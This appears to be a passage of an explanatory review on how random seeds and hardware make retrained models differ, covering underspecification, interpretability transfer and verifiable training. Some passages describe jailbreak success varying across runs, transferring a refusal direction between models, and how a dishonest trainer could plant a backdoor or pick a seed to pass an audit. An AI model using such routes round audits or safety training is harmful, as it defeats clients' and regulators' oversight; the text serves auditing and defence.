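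For large datasets, xRFM adds a tree that splits the data into smaller groups. It chooses the splits using a random subsample, so the model again depends somewhat on the seed. Beaglehole and colleagues compared xRFM with 31 other methods, including neural networks, on 300 tabular datasets. It ranked first on the 100 regression tasks and third on the classification tasks.

High performance on tabular data therefore does not seem to require an objective with many optima. This may not hold for language and images, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) addresses a remaining gap between RFMs and neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

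### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Because training can produce many solutions, test results for one of today's models may not hold for the next. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave differently when conditions change.

They trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained network. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

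| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across training runs, ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so we should expect the best and worst of 50 runs to be about 11 points apart. If errors on different pixelated images were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 0.18 points, so the runs really do differ in how well they handle pixelation. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which runs would do well on altered ones.

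D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, and performance varied more between copies on images from a camera type absent from training. Two copies whose probabilities were about equally reliable on the familiar cameras differed clearly in reliability on the new one. For a skin classifier, accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than on others, but sampling noise could explain most of this.

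Pseudodeterminism would make the copies agree without supplying the information missing from the data. In the two-weight regression, a ridge penalty makes every run predict 0.95 for the input (1, 0), but the data support 0 or 3 just as well. When runs disagree, we can at least see that the data don't determine the answer.

The disagreement matters to the people a model makes decisions about. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that retraining a deployed model can change the decision for the same person. Two models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. The solutions (1, 1) and (3, −1) both predict 2 for the input (1, 1), but only (3, −1) counts the second feature against the person. If retraining replaced one solution with the other, a person who asked for an explanation would get a different one for the same prediction.

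Developers can reduce such disagreements even without a unique optimum. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) correct outlying labels, repair local biases, and reconcile pairs of models where they disagree. Their methods reduced disagreement and kept accuracy competitive. For language models, Chang and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The pretraining data strongly influenced how often jailbreaks succeeded, but which ones succeeded depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on its data. A list of the jailbreaks that work on one model may therefore be wrong for a retrained one.

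### Carrying an interpretation to a new run

Researchers who interpret one network want their findings to hold after retraining. They often use a sparse autoencoder, which learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features it learns depend on its own random seed, so they can vary even if the language model's training is pseudodeterministic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activity from one fixed language model. Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

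The loss of reproducibility may be less serious than it sounds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Features that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions. Their individual directions differed between runs, but they tended to lie in the same region of the space of activity. In three dimensions, for example, the direction (1, 1, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each axis, below the study's threshold of 0.7 for a match, but the three axes together describe it perfectly.

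A tool built for one language model may need adapting before it works on another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one small transformer to another that differed only in its seed. The autoencoder reconstructed the second model's activity less accurately than always guessing the average would have. After McCann rotated that activity to line up with the first model's, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its original model. McCann concludes that such models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. This goes too far for the study's language models, which belong to the Pythia family, because Pythia runs that differ only in their seeds often give different answers to the same question.

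Translation can also work between quite different models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) mapped a direction that makes one model refuse requests into another model, using a ridge regression from the first model's activity to the second's. They did this for 100 pairs of models. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the mapped direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data raised this to 102%, while random directions had almost no effect. When the map was fitted only on mathematics problems, the mapped direction had 2% of the effect.

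An interpretation can therefore still apply after retraining if researchers know which inputs matter and check its translation to the new model. But finding the counterpart of a known mechanism does not reveal mechanisms that only the retrained model has.

### Checking someone else's training run

A company that pays another to train a model may want proof that the trainer used the agreed data and did not add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights. This would work for ridge regression with any seed and hardware, because correct runs produce nearly identical weights. For a deep network, even using the agreed seed is not enough. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, fixed the seed, software and deterministic settings, then trained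 a ResNet-50 on three types of graphics processor. The three models had different weights, and their accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%. It is risky for the auditor to accept weights that are merely close to its own, because a dishonest trainer can use the tolerance to forge a record of training.

Their solution starts by calculating in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding the result of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between processors begin in the last few bits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if results were rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3, and the two runs would start to diverge.

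The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions for the auditor to follow. In this example, the trainer logs "down", so the auditor also rounds to 2. But copying every direction would introduce errors. If the trainer rounds 2.001 down to 2 and the auditor has 1.999, copying "down" would give 1. So the trainer logs "ignore" for values that are safely away from a boundary, and the auditor rounds those as usual.

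Both sides also compute a short fingerprint of the weights at regular checkpoints. They combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, forming a tree with one fingerprint at the top that represents the whole run. If the top fingerprints differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge can then rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, instead of the whole run.

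Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three processors, both for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The main burden is storing the log, which for the ResNet-50 takes about 96 megabytes per step after compression, or about 7.5 terabytes for all 100 passes over the data. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged directions per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones. Cryptographic proofs need no trusted auditor but are much slower. One system took 22 minutes for a single training step of another network, compared with 6 seconds for this method.

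The auditor still needs enough computing power to repeat the training, and the method does not yet cover training spread over many machines. A trainer who knows the auditor's hardware could also choose some rounding directions to influence the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives little control, because few values lie near a rounding boundary and the resulting models differ less than models trained on reordered data.

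The choice of seed could be a bigger loophole. If 1% of seeds produce a trait that the trainer wants and the client doesn't, a trainer who tries 300 seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The trainer could then deliver that model and pass the audit without falsifying anything. Letting the client choose the seed would largely close this loophole, and pseudodeterministic training would eliminate it.

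### When are two models the same?

Regulators also need to know which model they are dealing with. The EU's AI Act requires the "identification and traceability of the AI system". A fingerprint can identify one file of weights, but it changes completely after any retraining. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that it is a matter of convention whether a retrained model is an update or a new model.

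Glukhov considers judging whether two models are the same by their behaviour, their weights or their training process. Tests of behaviour can show that two models differ, but no finite set of tests can establish that they always agree. Many different weight settings compute the same function, so comparing weights requires a rule for picking one of them, such as sorting the hidden units. Comparing training processes still requires defining when two runs count as the same. Glukhov therefore asks researchers and regulators to state which standard they use and how much difference they tolerate.

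One objection is that similar behaviour is enough for practical purposes. Glukhov replies that someone could modify a model to pass every test but misbehave on one special input. This is a serious concern for a model from an untrusted supplier, but for ordinary use, tests can give useful statistical guarantees. If two models agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind.

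If training were pseudodeterministic, anyone with the recipe and the data could recreate the same model, up to symmetry, to check a claim about it. Regulators would still need a convention for updates, because new data would produce a new model.

### What variety is good for

Differences between runs are also useful. If three classifiers are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Real networks gain less because some images are hard for all of them. Identical classifiers gain nothing from voting, so ensembles of pseudodeterministic models need another source of variety, such as different subsets of the data.

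Developers can also choose among runs. If accuracy on pixelated images is normally distributed across runs, the best of 50 ResNet-50 runs should reach about 25%, compared with an average of 19.7%, and lose almost no ordinary accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes searches among equally accurate models for one that discriminates less. Selection works only for properties that developers can measure, and they need fresh data to check that the chosen model did not score well just by chance.

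Many uses don't require retraining to produce the same model. A company that sorts its post by machine needs a model that misreads few addresses, and it matters little if a retrained model misreads different ones. If a computer can check each answer, as it can with a formal proof, users don't need to know which run produced it. Reproducibility matters more when a decision affects a particular person, or when the evidence that a model is safe comes from tests on an earlier version.
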